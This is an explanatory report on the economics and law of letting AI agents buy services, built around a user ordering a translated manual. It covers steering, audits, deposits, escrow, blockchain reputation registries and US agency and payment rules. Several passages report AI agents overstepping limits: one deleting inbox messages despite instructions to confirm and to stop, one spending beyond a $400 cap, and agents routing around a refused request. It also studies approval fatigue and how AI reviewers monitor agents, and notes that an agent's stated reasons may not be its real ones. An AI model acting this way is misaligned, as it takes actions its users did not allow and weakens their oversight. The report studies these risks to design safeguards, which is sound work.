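If the agent misses just over 25% of flaws instead of 20%, the expert contract is no longer worth offering. Testing the agent on human translations wouldn't reveal the problem, because its accuracy on those hasn't changed. These miss rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on the models and the text. But the example suggests that a deployer should test the agent on the cheapest drafts a provider could submit, not on a general sample.

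A mistake in choosing can also make a mistake in checking more likely. An agent that hired a provider because of its polished claims may also believe the equally polished note attached to the translation. If the agent misses half of the flawed translations from such a provider, the provider collects the $667 bonus 62% of the time. Mira then pays $413 on average for work worth $400. If the two mistakes were independent, she would come out $107 ahead on average.

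Multiplying the rates can also confuse the quality of the work with the agent's verdict on it. An expert produces a sound translation 90% of the time and the agent recognises 80% of those, so 72% of translations are both sound and approved. Mira still gets a sound translation 90% of the time, because a wrongful rejection affects the provider's pay but not the text.

### Losses that begin further up the chain

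An AI agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still pass on somebody else's mistake. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, study a client who hires a wealth manager, who in turn gives the work to an AI system. The manager is the client's agent and the AI system's principal, much as Mira's deployer stands between her and the AI agent. They treat the AI as having no aims of its own and split the total loss into three parts:

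total loss = disclosure loss + translation loss + execution loss

The disclosure loss comes from what the client didn't tell the manager. The translation loss arises when the manager turns the client's wishes and the firm's own terms into instructions. The execution loss arises when the AI departs from those instructions. A better model can reduce only the execution loss. If two clients with different needs look identical in the information the AI receives, no rule based on that information can guarantee the best choice for both, so the AI has to ask a question or find more evidence.

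Kurz and colleagues tested eight decisions for four invented clients, with the instructions followed exactly. Leaving out a client's debts led to two portfolios without enough ready cash. Leaving out the manager's terms led to two services the firm lacked the capacity to deliver. Weighing the two sides' interests wrongly changed four other choices.

Even with the intended weights, the system chose a more expensive service than was best for the client in six of the eight decisions. Each of these choices cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264 and gained the manager between €3,062 and €10,381, so the combined value rose. This wasn't a mistake by the AI, because its instructions openly gave weight to the manager's interests.

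The execution loss looked small, as a language model made all 32 intended decisions with each of three styles of instruction. But software had already calculated the outcome of every option for it, which made its task much easier than judging translators from their websites. The cases are also artificial, and the paper appeared in the journal of the institute where several of its authors work. The paper is more useful for identifying where losses occur than for estimating their size.

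The three parts can partly cancel out. Suppose Mira can choose between an expert freelancer, who would leave her with $600 after the price, an expert agency, which would leave her with $500, and a cheap freelancer, who would leave her with $200. She forgets to mention that the manual contains safety warnings, so the cheap freelancer looks best from her description. Under the deployer's instructions, the agent penalises all freelancers enough that it picks the agency instead. The disclosure loss is $400, the translation loss is −$300 and the execution loss is zero, for a total of $100.

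If the deployer removed its penalty, the agent would hire the cheap freelancer, and Mira's loss would rise to $400. If she mentioned the warnings but the penalty stayed, the agent would still pick the agency, and she would lose $100. She would get the expert freelancer only if both problems were fixed. An improvement at one link can leave the user no better off, or even worse off, while a fault remains at another.

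### When an added link lowers the total loss

Mira could avoid the deployer's conflicts of interest by choosing the translator and checking the work herself. Suppose she would judge the result correctly 95% of the time, but the whole job would take $200 worth of her time. She would keep $518 − $200 = $318, compared with $407 if she used an 80% accurate agent that doesn't steer. She is therefore better off using the agent, even though it is less accurate. The agent's lower accuracy costs her $111, so she should do the job herself only if it would take less than $111 worth of her time.

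A dishonest agent can still be worth having. If the agent steered 10% of her orders, Mira would keep $377 on average, more than the $318 she would keep by doing everything herself. Once it steers more than 19%, she should have it buy the cheap process for $50 and skip the inspection.

An intermediary can also use information that would take too long to pass on. Mookherjee describes models that limit how many messages the parties can exchange or how many contingencies a contract can contain. In these models, a contractor that knows more than it can report makes better decisions than a principal relying on its reports. The gain outweighs the loss of control if the conditions about visible subcontracts, the order of contracting and risk are met. Otherwise, direct contracting can be better. An AI agent that has read forty translators' portfolios knows far more than Mira could absorb from a summary,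 so the case for letting it decide is strong if she can see whom it paid and how much.

Whether a buyer should deal with several providers through one intermediary also depends on whether they compete for the same job or supply different parts of it. If two translators compete for a job, an intermediary that resells their work at its own price suppresses the competition between them and leaves the buyer worse off. But Mira's manual may also need a typesetter to fit the French text around the diagrams. The translator and the typesetter each have a reason to ask for a high price, and neither considers that the other would lose an order if a high total made her drop the project. An intermediary that deals with both does consider this and may ask for less overall. Mookherjee reports that the buyer gains in this case, though only under fairly restrictive assumptions about costs. Mira's agent should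 therefore show her the translators' competing quotes instead of reselling one at its own price, but she might do better to let it sell her translation and typesetting as a package.

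## How much checking by the user pays for itself?

An AI agent that judges translations with 80% accuracy leaves Mira with about $407 per order. A more accurate check would leave her with more, but it requires money or time.

### What one check is worth

Suppose Mira hires an independent reviewer who judges a translation correctly 95% of the time. The bonus needed for expert work falls from $667 to $444, and she keeps about $518, so the review is worth at most about $111 per order. If a French-speaking electrician charges $40 an hour, that would cover about two and three-quarter hours of review.

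Mira has to announce the review beforehand and lower the bonus. If she left the bonus at $667, her average payment would rise from $493 to $573, because the reviewer would reject fewer sound translations.

The $111 is rent that moves from the provider to Mira, so the review creates no value. A review can create value if the agent is less accurate. With a 70% accurate agent, Mira would do best to buy the cheap process and keep $350. Adding the reviewer would make the expert contract worthwhile and create $300 of value before the reviewer's fee. Mira would get $168 of that and the provider $132.

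The same review is worth only $28 if the agent is already 90% accurate. The review is worth more if a flawed manual can do harm. Suppose a flawed manual would cost Mira $5,000 in claims, and she has every rejected translation corrected before printing. With the reviewer, 0.5% of expert translations are flawed but approved, down from 2%, which is worth another $75 per order.

Mira and her deployer can check in several ways:

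| Check | What it shows about the AI agent | What it shows about the provider | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap or list of allowed providers | Attempts to exceed the limits | Nothing new, unless somebody tests providers for the list | Bad choices within the limits |
| Approval of each purchase | Whom it wants to pay, and how much | Name and price | Rejected alternatives; quality of the work |
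| Review of logs | How widely it searched; patterns across orders | Only what the agent recorded | Providers missing from the search tool |
| Random audit | Whether its verdicts are right | Whether the audited work is sound | Flaws in the other orders |
| Second AI | Choices and verdicts that another model rejects | Flaws that the second model can recognise | Mistakes that both models make |

### Caps and lists of allowed providers

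A spending cap takes Mira almost no effort to set, but the agent may not follow a limit that exists only in her instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Having a payment company enforce the cap is safer. The cap should cover total spending as well as each order, because otherwise the agent could place ten $400 orders.

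A list of tested providers can improve quality, which a cap cannot do. When half of all translators are experts, a list that contains only experts is worth $150 per order. The deployer can spread the cost of testing over thousands of orders. But if it also decides who gets on the list, it can favour its partners.

Limits can also change as an agent builds a track record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework in which agents that have earned little trust have low spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a good reputation work with little intervention. An agent that passes on part of a task would give only the access needed for that part, so the translator would get the manual but not Mira's card details.

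### Why people stop reading approval requests

Yan tested how well people supervise an AI agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, followed a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and other tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action, and another only those that an AI reviewer flagged. A third group set rules in advance for whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask first or was never allowed to spend, send, delete or read private data.

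| Arrangement | Approval requests per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked | Insurance approved when asked | Lounge pass approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% | 35% | 32% |
| AI reviewer | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% | 50% | 39% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% | 61% | 61% |

The AI reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. The rules did worst because most participants put off the decision. Of the 35 rules about spending, 31 required the agent to ask first, and participants then usually said yes.

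The ranking is uncertain because Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and because nobody was spending their own money. Some travellers may also have wanted the insurance, so approving it wasn't always a mistake.

Each approval in the first group took about eight seconds, which costs about 4.4 cents if the user's time is worth $20 an hour. That is nearly half the price of a ten-cent data query. The first group refused about two-thirds of the unrequested purchases. Even if users caught that share of bad ten-cent purchases, and each bad purchase was a total loss, approval would pay for itself only if about two-thirds of all such purchases were bad. Approving 1,000 of them a day would also take more than two hours. Tomašev and colleagues propose a floor below which an agent skips the elaborate checks, because they could cost more than the task is worth.

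For Mira's $400 order, eight seconds is cheap, but the approval screen tells her almost nothing about the translator's work.

People also pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The best measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its programming agent. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

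Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an AI reviewer, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Careless testers may also have got through 50 requests more often than careful ones, which would exaggerate the decline. But other evidence also suggests a decline. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Many users avoid the requests entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with AI agents and files. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

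*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated approvals, an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another, in which users approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully.

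For Mira, a plan could list three translators, the agent's reasons for shortlisting them and a maximum price. It would show her alternatives that the payment screen leaves out. It could also reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, attaching a file and asking a stranger for a quote both look harmless, but together they could disclose an unpublished manual.

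Refusing a request may not stop the agent, because *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal. If Mira rejects a translator because she wants to postpone the job, the agent may find a different translator, so she should tell it why she refused.

### Logs and random audits

A log can reveal steering that a user would miss when approving purchases one at a time. Suppose the agent chose at random among ten equally good translation agencies, one of which was the deployer's partner. The partner would have only about a 1% chance of getting four or more of ten orders. A user who found that many in the log would have good reason to ask questions, though the partner might be better than the others.

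Mira orders too few translations to see such a pattern, so somebody would have to pool logs from many users. The log also contains little about the translators beyond what they told the agent. The agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, a problem Tomašev and colleagues also raise. A record of which providers the agent found, what they quoted and whom it paid is therefore more useful than its explanation.

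An audit checks the work itself. Mira's deployer could pick some finished translations at random, send them to the 95% accurate reviewer and rely on its agent for the rest. If the provider can't tell which orders the deployer will pick and the bonus is the same for all of them, only the average accuracy of the checks affects the provider's choice of process. The table shows what Mira would keep if each review cost $100.

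| Share of orders reviewed | Average accuracy | Mira keeps before review costs | Gain per review | Mira keeps after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $407 | – | $407 |
| 10% | 81.5% | $423 | $159 | $413 |
| 25% | 83.75% | $444 | $148 | $419 |
| 50% | 87.5% | $473 | $133 | $423 |
| 100% | 95% | $518 | $111 | $418 |

Reviewing half the orders is better than reviewing all of them, because an improvement in accuracy lowers the rent more when the check is less accurate to begin with. If each review cost $150, reviewing a small share of orders would still be worthwhile, even though reviewing every order would lose money.

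Audits also measure the agent's accuracy. Comparing its verdicts with the reviewer's on 100 orders would give an estimate to within about eight percentage points, leaving aside the reviewer's own errors. But the provider has to believe that the audits will happen, and a deployer on a flat subscription saves $100 each time it skips one.

### Using a second AI

A second AI is often much cheaper than a human reviewer and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. Adding the human testers would have helped very little, since they caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands the AI missed. They caught 13.6% overall, so the commands the AI missed were also harder for people to catch.

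These results don't apply directly to choosing a translator. A reviewer can often recognise a dangerous command by reading it, but a user can't tell from a translator's listing whether anyone will revise the draft.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest having several agents judge the same result and rewarding those that agree with the majority. Suppose three agents are each 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which would be worth about $81 per order to Mira, but if they share all their errors, the majority vote is worth nothing.

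The framework describes three other ways to verify work. The buyer can inspect it directly, hire a trusted third party to check it, or ask for a cryptographic proof. A proof can show that a program ran correctly, but not that a translator understood a safety warning. The framework therefore recommends dividing a task until the buyer can verify each part. For a translated manual, software could check the measurements and an electrician could check the warnings, but somebody would still have to decide whether the instructions made sense as a whole.

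For longer chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one it hired and send a signed report back up the chain. Mira would then have to judge only how well her own agent checks others, perhaps with an outside certifier's help. The signature would prove who wrote the report, but not that the translation was sound. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested whether the framework saves more than it costs.

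### Supervising many agents

A business may have several AI agents working on one purchase, for example to find suppliers, compare quotes and check the results. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a team whose designer can measure only its total output, with some error. The designer pays each agent a bonus *b* for each unit of measured output. Larger teams are harder to measure, and agents dislike uncertain pay, so more measurement error normally calls for a smaller bonus. But the designer can shrink the team instead. If the variance of the measurement error grows in proportion to *n*^*γ*, where *n* is the number of agents and *γ* is greater than 1, the best bonus is:

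*b* = *q* × (*γ* − 1) ÷ *γ*

Here *q* is the price of a unit of output. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the measurement error. With *γ* = 2, the bonus is always half the price. If the typical measurement error doubles, the designer halves the team's size and keeps the bonus the same.

Ray then adds a supervisor that can reduce the measurement error but has to be paid to make the effort. The supervisor is worth least when the error is very small, because a simple automatic monitor is then good enough, or very large, because motivating the supervisor becomes too expensive. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers.

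All this assumes identical agents that respond to pay and dislike risk. Ray argues that agents would dislike risk because a low payoff could exhaust their budget and shut them down. But promised bonuses had no detectable effect on the language models that Belotti and colleagues tested, so the theory fits a team of outside firms better than copies of an AI model. The advice to use fewer agents when their work is hard to measure may still be sensible for both.

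Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, ask who should check whom when each worker learns something that helps in judging similar work. The model has no AI agents in it. The principal knows the answer to one task and pays the workers to find the answers to others. Each worker gets a bonus if its answer matches that of whoever checks it. A worker that guesses still matches half the time, so the average payment needed is:

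payment = *c* × (1 + e^(*λd*))

Here *c* is the cost of doing the work, *d* is the distance between the worker's task and the checker's, and *λ* measures how quickly tasks become less alike with distance. Suppose the work costs $10, and *λd* is 1 between the principal and the first worker and 1 between the first worker and the second. If the principal checks both workers directly, it pays them $37 and $84, or $121 in total. If it checks the first worker and uses that worker's answer to check the second, it pays $74 in total, or $37 to each.

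The workers could also check each other, which would cost even less. But then both might do no work, because an answer produced without work is useless for checking another. Ichihashi and colleagues therefore require a contract that rules out this outcome. Under the cheapest such contract, checks run only down the chain.

Secret checks can reduce the cost further. The principal occasionally gives two workers the same task without telling them and promises a large bonus if their answers match. As these checks become rarer and the bonus larger, the average payment approaches 2*c* per worker, or $40 for both. As with Mira's promise of $40,000 for one translation in 100, this works only if workers believe that the principal could pay.

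These results support letting Mira check her agent while the agent checks the translator, since she can read the agent's log but can't judge French. But the model assumes that a worker who makes the effort always finds the right answer. Two agents running the same AI model may agree on a wrong answer, and a bonus for matching answers would reward them for it.

### What a mandate records

Checking whether an agent stayed within its instructions requires a reliable record of what they were. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports. A mandate fills this gap with a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy and within what limits. For Mira's order, it could work like this:

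1. The agent turns her request into specific terms: one French translation of this manual, for no more than $400, from a translator on her approved list, ordered by Friday.
2. Mira reads the terms and signs them digitally on her phone. If anyone changes the $400 to $4,000 afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
3. The agent chooses a translator and attaches the translator's signed offer of $380.
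4. The payment company checks the signatures, the date, the price and the approved list. It also checks that nobody has already used the mandate.
5. If everything matches, the payment goes through, and the company stores the mandate with the offer and the receipt.

In Mastercard's pilot, sellers already verified a signed payment voucher before delivering. A mandate would add the user's instructions, so an auditor could compare them with the purchase.

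The record is less useful when the terms are vague. If Mira signed "get this manual translated" with no limits, almost any order would comply. She might also sign without reading, especially if she had to sign dozens of mandates a week. A mandate shows what she signed, which may matter in a dispute over who bears a loss, but it doesn't show that she understood it.

It also doesn't prove that the purchase was wise. The payment company can check that $380 is less than $400 and that the translator is on the list. If Mira adds that the translator must use an expert process, the company can't check this, and a provider that runs the manual through translation software can sign the same offer an expert would.

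## What can a deposit, a guarantee or a reputation secure?

A signed offer tells Mira more if the provider also agrees to lose money when the work fails.

### How a deposit replaces rent

An inspector who is right 80% of the time passes 74% of expert translations and 44% of cheap ones, so the provider will choose the expert process only if passing leaves it at least $667 better off than failing. Without a deposit, Mira has to pay all of this as a bonus. With one, the provider puts up part of it:

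payment for work that passes + deposit lost on work that fails = $667

| Deposit | Payment if the work passes | Provider's average profit | Mira keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $667 | $243 | $407 |
| $100 | $567 | $143 | $507 |
| $243 | $423 | $0 | $650 |

In the last row, an expert collects $423 on 74% of its orders and forfeits $243 to Mira on the rest. It nets an average of $250 per order, which equals its cost, so it earns no rent and Mira keeps the full $650.

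A slightly larger deposit also helps with hidden information. The $667 bonus attracts providers that have no experts, because they earn $243 from it too. If Mira instead pays $449 and requires a $317 deposit, an expert still breaks even, but a provider that can only run the cheap process loses $30 per order on average, so it has no reason to apply. Mira would have to add a few dollars to attract the expert.

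A deposit can also replace some monitoring. The 95% accurate reviewer would reduce the deposit from $243 to $132, but Mira would keep $650 either way, before paying any reviewer's fee. So she would need the reviewer only if a flawed manual could do harm or providers couldn't afford the larger deposit.

### What the deposit costs

An honest expert fails inspection 26% of the time, usually because the inspector wrongly rejects a sound translation. Each failure costs the expert $493: the $250 spent on the work plus the $243 deposit. Over three orders, the expert has a 17% chance of failing at least twice, which leaves a net loss of at least $813. Freelancers are the most likely to refuse such terms.

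Some honest freelancers won't have $243 to put up. If Mira insists on the full deposit, she loses a freelancer who could offer $100 and leave her with $507. She could instead let newcomers start without a deposit and build one from their earnings, since the average profit on one such order is $243.

A deposit also ties up money. A freelancer who borrows it at 20% a year pays about $4 in interest if inspection takes a month, but $24 if Mira waits six months for electricians to report errors.

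A dishonest buyer is a bigger problem. If Mira falsely reports that a good translation failed, she gains $667 with or without a deposit. But the deposit raises the honest provider's loss from $250 to $493, so the provider has more reason to distrust her. Sending forfeited deposits to a charity would cut her gain from lying to $423, but it would also cost her an average of $63 per order because she would no longer receive them.

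### Escrow and its judge

In escrow, a third party holds the money until someone decides whether the work is acceptable. If providers don't trust Mira's verdict, she may be able to buy only the cheap process, which leaves her with $350. With a full deposit and a neutral judge who is right 80% of the time, she would keep $650 minus the judge's fee. That judge is therefore worth up to $300 per order to her.

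*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, describes escrow for automated buyers and sellers. The buyer names an evaluator to judge the work and pays the agreed price into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The provider then submits a reference to its work. If the evaluator approves the work, the contract pays the provider. If the evaluator rejects it or misses the deadline, the buyer can get the money back.

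The basic version holds only the buyer's money, so the provider can lose no more than its payment. Mira would still have to offer the $667 bonus and leave the provider a $243 rent. Optional add-ons can hold the provider's money too, but the draft's example is for exchanging currencies, not guaranteeing quality.

The draft also lets the buyer be the evaluator, so the buyer may again be tempted to reject good work. A buyer could get a refund without lying, just by staying silent until the deadline, and the draft provides no appeal.

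An outside evaluator may have the opposite bias. In the sample code that accompanies the draft, the evaluator receives a percentage of the price only if it approves the work. At 5%, it would earn $20 for approving a $400 translation. A fixed fee for every verdict would remove this bias.

A provider could also bribe the evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, lists bribery among four ways to corrupt the evaluator. In another, the provider's owner secretly runs the evaluator. In a third, an attacker creates many evaluators so that a buyer is likely to pick one of them. With a full deposit, guaranteed approval would raise a cheap provider's average profit from zero to $373. If Mira could detect one bribe in ten, the evaluator would have to post its own deposit of more than $3,730 to make accepting a $373 bribe unprofitable.

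Some tasks don't need a person or an AI to judge the result. *SoK* (2026), a different survey with the same short title, tested the escrow on tasks that asked for a hash, a short code calculated from a document. A smart contract can recalculate the code and accept only the right answer, but no similar calculation can check whether a translation is sound.

### Who has something to lose?

The AI agent can't post a bond because it owns nothing. It may control a wallet, but if the wallet holds Mira's money, forfeiting the bond would punish Mira. The deployer therefore has to post any bond for the agent's conduct.

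In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell found that people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, engage in risky activities too often and have less reason to buy insurance. The 95% accurate reviewer, for example, cuts the chance of printing a flawed manual by 1.5 percentage points. If each flawed manual leads to $5,000 in claims, the check prevents $75 of harm on average. A firm that would have to pay the whole claim would therefore buy the check for $60. A firm with only $3,000 in assets would skip it, because the check would save the firm only $45 on average.

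A $4,000 bond would make the check worth buying, since 1.5% of $4,000 is $60. A bond smaller than the possible harm can therefore still lead to proper care, although it wouldn't cover the whole claim. A large deployer may not need a bond, but it could run its shopping agent through a subsidiary with few assets.

A bond against steering has to grow with the number of orders. Without a provider's deposit, a cheap provider could pay the deployer a commission of up to $243 per order. If audits caught one steered order in ten, the deployer would have to forfeit at least $2,430 for each one caught to offset that commission. A deployer that steered 1,000 orders would expect to be caught 100 times, so its bond would need to be at least $243,000.

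### Warranties and insurance

A warranty is a promise to pay later, so it ties up no money, but its value depends on whether the provider can and will pay. A cash warranty costs an expert less than it costs a provider that uses the cheap process. If each promised $500 for work that failed inspection, the expert would pay $130 per order on average and the cheap provider $280.

A promise to redo a job until it passes discourages careful work, because several careless attempts cost the seller less than one careful one. Mira's AI agent should therefore give little weight to "free revisions until you're satisfied".

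Insurance can protect an expert from bad luck, but it can also remove the incentive the deposit creates. Suppose an insurer reimburses every forfeited $243. The provider then loses only the $423 payment when its work fails, so the expert process brings in 0.3 × $423 = $127 more on average than the cheap one. That is less than the extra $200 it costs, so the provider switches to the cheap process.

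The insurer could prevent this by basing the premium on the provider's process. A fair premium would be $63 for expert work and $136 for cheap work. The $73 difference, added to the $127, restores the $200 incentive. But the insurer, instead of Mira, would then have to monitor which process the provider uses. An insurer that covers thousands of orders has more data for this than Mira does.

### Reputation as a bond

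In 1981, the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed how the profit from future sales can keep a seller honest. Suppose every customer pays $423 whether or not the work passes inspection, but all of them leave for good after one failure. An expert earns a profit of $173 per order and fails 26% of the time, so its reputation is worth $173 ÷ 0.26, or about $667. Using the cheap process once would save it $200 but raise its chance of losing that reputation by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $200. The $423 price is therefore just high enough to remove the gain from using the cheap process.

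Mira would keep $477, more than with a bonus alone but less than with a full deposit. The calculation assumes that the provider values future profit as much as profit today, and that every customer hears about the failure.

It also assumes that the provider can't return under a new name. If a new identity cost $10 and immediately attracted customers at the full price, losing the old one would cost only $10. Newcomers would need to face a disadvantage worth at least $667, such as an entry fee or a period of low-paid work. Honest newcomers would bear this cost too, a problem that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed in 2001.

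Reputation can even make cheating more tempting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a service that handles customers' money and could run off with some of it. A better reputation brings in more future income, but it also brings in more money to steal. If the service has to post a deposit equal to a share *s* of the money it handles, stealing gains it nothing immediately when:

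*s* ≥ (*θ* − *f* − *K*/*v*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

*v* is the amount the service handles, *θ* is the share it could steal, *f* is its normal fee, *K* is the cost of starting again and *a* is the cost of tying up each dollar. The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work and the value of future business. Suppose the service handles $10,000, could steal 80% of it and charges 5%. Starting again costs $500, and tying up money costs 1%. The deposit would have to be about $7,070. If the service handled $100,000, the deposit would be about $75,250, a larger share of the amount handled, because starting again would still cost only $500.

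The model is purely theoretical. It fits a deployer that holds many users' budgets better than it fits a translator, who can gain only the fee for one job.

### Registries for automated buyers and sellers

The best-studied attempt to give AI agents a lasting reputation is the standard proposed in *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025). It has three public registries, for identities, customer reviews and independent checks of an agent's work. The identity and review registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and, days later, on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

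Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied Ethereum, BNB and Base up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents across the three networks. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. The registry for independent checks wasn't operating on any of the three.

The reviews were even less reliable. At least 98.7% of those on each network came without proof of payment or a link to a task. An intermediate draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required the provider to authorise each reviewer, though it acknowledged that fake identities could still inflate scores. The version in use lets anyone review an agent except its owner or operator, and the owner can get around this restriction by using a second wallet.

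The scoring method makes cheating even easier. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, yet a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. On Base, one fake review costs about a quarter of a cent and can typically lift an agent's average above 90 out of 100. A median would resist a single extreme score, but not a large number of fake reviews.

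Xiong and colleagues also flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB and 90.6% on Base as probably coordinated, because the reviewers' wallets got their first money from a shared source. These figures probably overstate the fraud, since one company may legitimately fund the wallets of many unrelated customers. The missing proof of payment is stronger evidence against the reviews because it doesn't depend on who funded the wallets.

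Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a real payment, but a provider can meet that requirement by paying itself. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, which could be fake trade or a company's internal bookkeeping. The company relaying each payment covered the network fee of about a quarter of a cent.

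These findings also change what Chainalysis' similar count shows about demand. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to services listed in the main x402 catalogue, but as much as $20.3 million could be genuine, because they couldn't identify most of the other recipients.

| Arrangement | What the seller or judge can lose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| x402 payment | Nothing, since the buyer pays first | In use, but genuine demand is uncertain |
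| ERC-8004 identities and reviews | A reputation that is cheap to replace or fake | In use |
| ERC-8004 independent checks | Depends on the checking service | Not operating on the three networks by May |
| ERC-8183 escrow | The seller's payment | Draft, with little sign of use |
| Deposits from escrow evaluators | The evaluator's deposit | Proposed |
| Insurance pools for AI agents | Depends on the policy | Proposed |

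The evidence that anyone uses the escrow comes from its developers' discussion forum. In an undated post about *ERC-8183*, one developer welcomed the first commercial deployment they knew of. Another post proposed that evaluators put up deposits larger than what they could gain from corruption. But an evaluator project that reported its progress in the *ERC-8183* thread was still on a test network and required no deposit. Insurance seems further off. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) finds that Agentverse, a platform for AI agents, has payments and star ratings but no insurance or enforced service guarantees.

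Mira's deployer could take deposits without a blockchain by withholding $243 for each open order from the money it owes a translation agency, and releasing it when the work passes. But the deployer would then both hold the money and judge the work, so an independent inspector would have to decide when the agency forfeits its deposit.

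## Who bears the loss when the purchase goes wrong?

If nobody has put up a deposit, the law and the parties' contracts decide who pays for a bad purchase. Mira's order could fail in four ways:

1. The agent exceeds its instructions. Mira sets a limit of $400, and the agent pays an agency $900 for work she could have bought for $400.
2. The agent follows its instructions badly. It spends $400 on a translation for hobbyists in Paris, although Mira has told it that the readers are electricians in Quebec.
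3. The deployer steers the order to a partner that has only the cheap process.
4. The agent makes a sensible choice, but the translator promises expert work and runs the cheap process.

### What the agent can commit its user to

US courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its rules, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told or shown it. It has apparent authority if something the principal did leads the seller to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal.

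The agent has actual authority to spend only up to Mira's $400 limit. But if she had linked the agent to her account with the agency and paid for earlier $900 orders without complaint, the agency could reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to spend $900. Mira would then owe the full price and could try to recover the extra $500 from the deployer.

If there were no apparent authority, she would owe nothing unless she approved the order afterwards, for instance by knowingly keeping the translation. The agency could instead seek compensation from whoever claimed to act for her, because a person who makes a contract in someone else's name implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so.

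These rules were written for agents who are people or companies. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a court might regard the order as Mira's own act. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no one reviews what it does. A private spending limit would then give Mira little protection against a seller who didn't know about it.

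### Why the translator usually isn't a subagent

Section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions the agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the translator were a subagent, Mira could hold the deployer responsible for a skimped translation.

An outside translator usually doesn't fit the definition. The deployer has agreed only to find and pay a translator. The translator also sells Mira a finished text and doesn't deal with anyone else on her behalf. The deployer must choose the translator with reasonable care, but it doesn't guarantee the work.

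The answer changes if the deployer hires another company's AI agent to search for translators and place the order. That company would be doing the deployer's own job, so it could well be a subagent. The answer also changes if the deployer sells Mira the translation at a price it sets, because the deployer would then be the seller and would owe her a proper translation no matter who did the work.

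### When sharing payment details counts as permission

US payment rules matter more than the Restatement in deciding whether Mira or her bank bears the loss. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Under it, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless she had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The official commentary applies this rule to a relative or co-worker who spends more than agreed, so the consumer is fully liable.

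A legal alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, applies the same rule to AI agents. If Mira gives the deployer her debit card details and the agent spends $900, the bank can treat the payment as authorised. If a thief stole the details from the deployer and used them, Mira would not have authorised the payment, and her liability would usually be limited if she reported the theft promptly.

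| US rule | When the user bears a payment outside her instructions | What it offers her for bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E (consumer debit cards and transfers) | She gave the agent access and hadn't told the bank to stop it | Nothing, though the card network may allow a chargeback |
| Regulation Z (credit cards) | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | A dispute over work that she rejects or that doesn't arrive as agreed |
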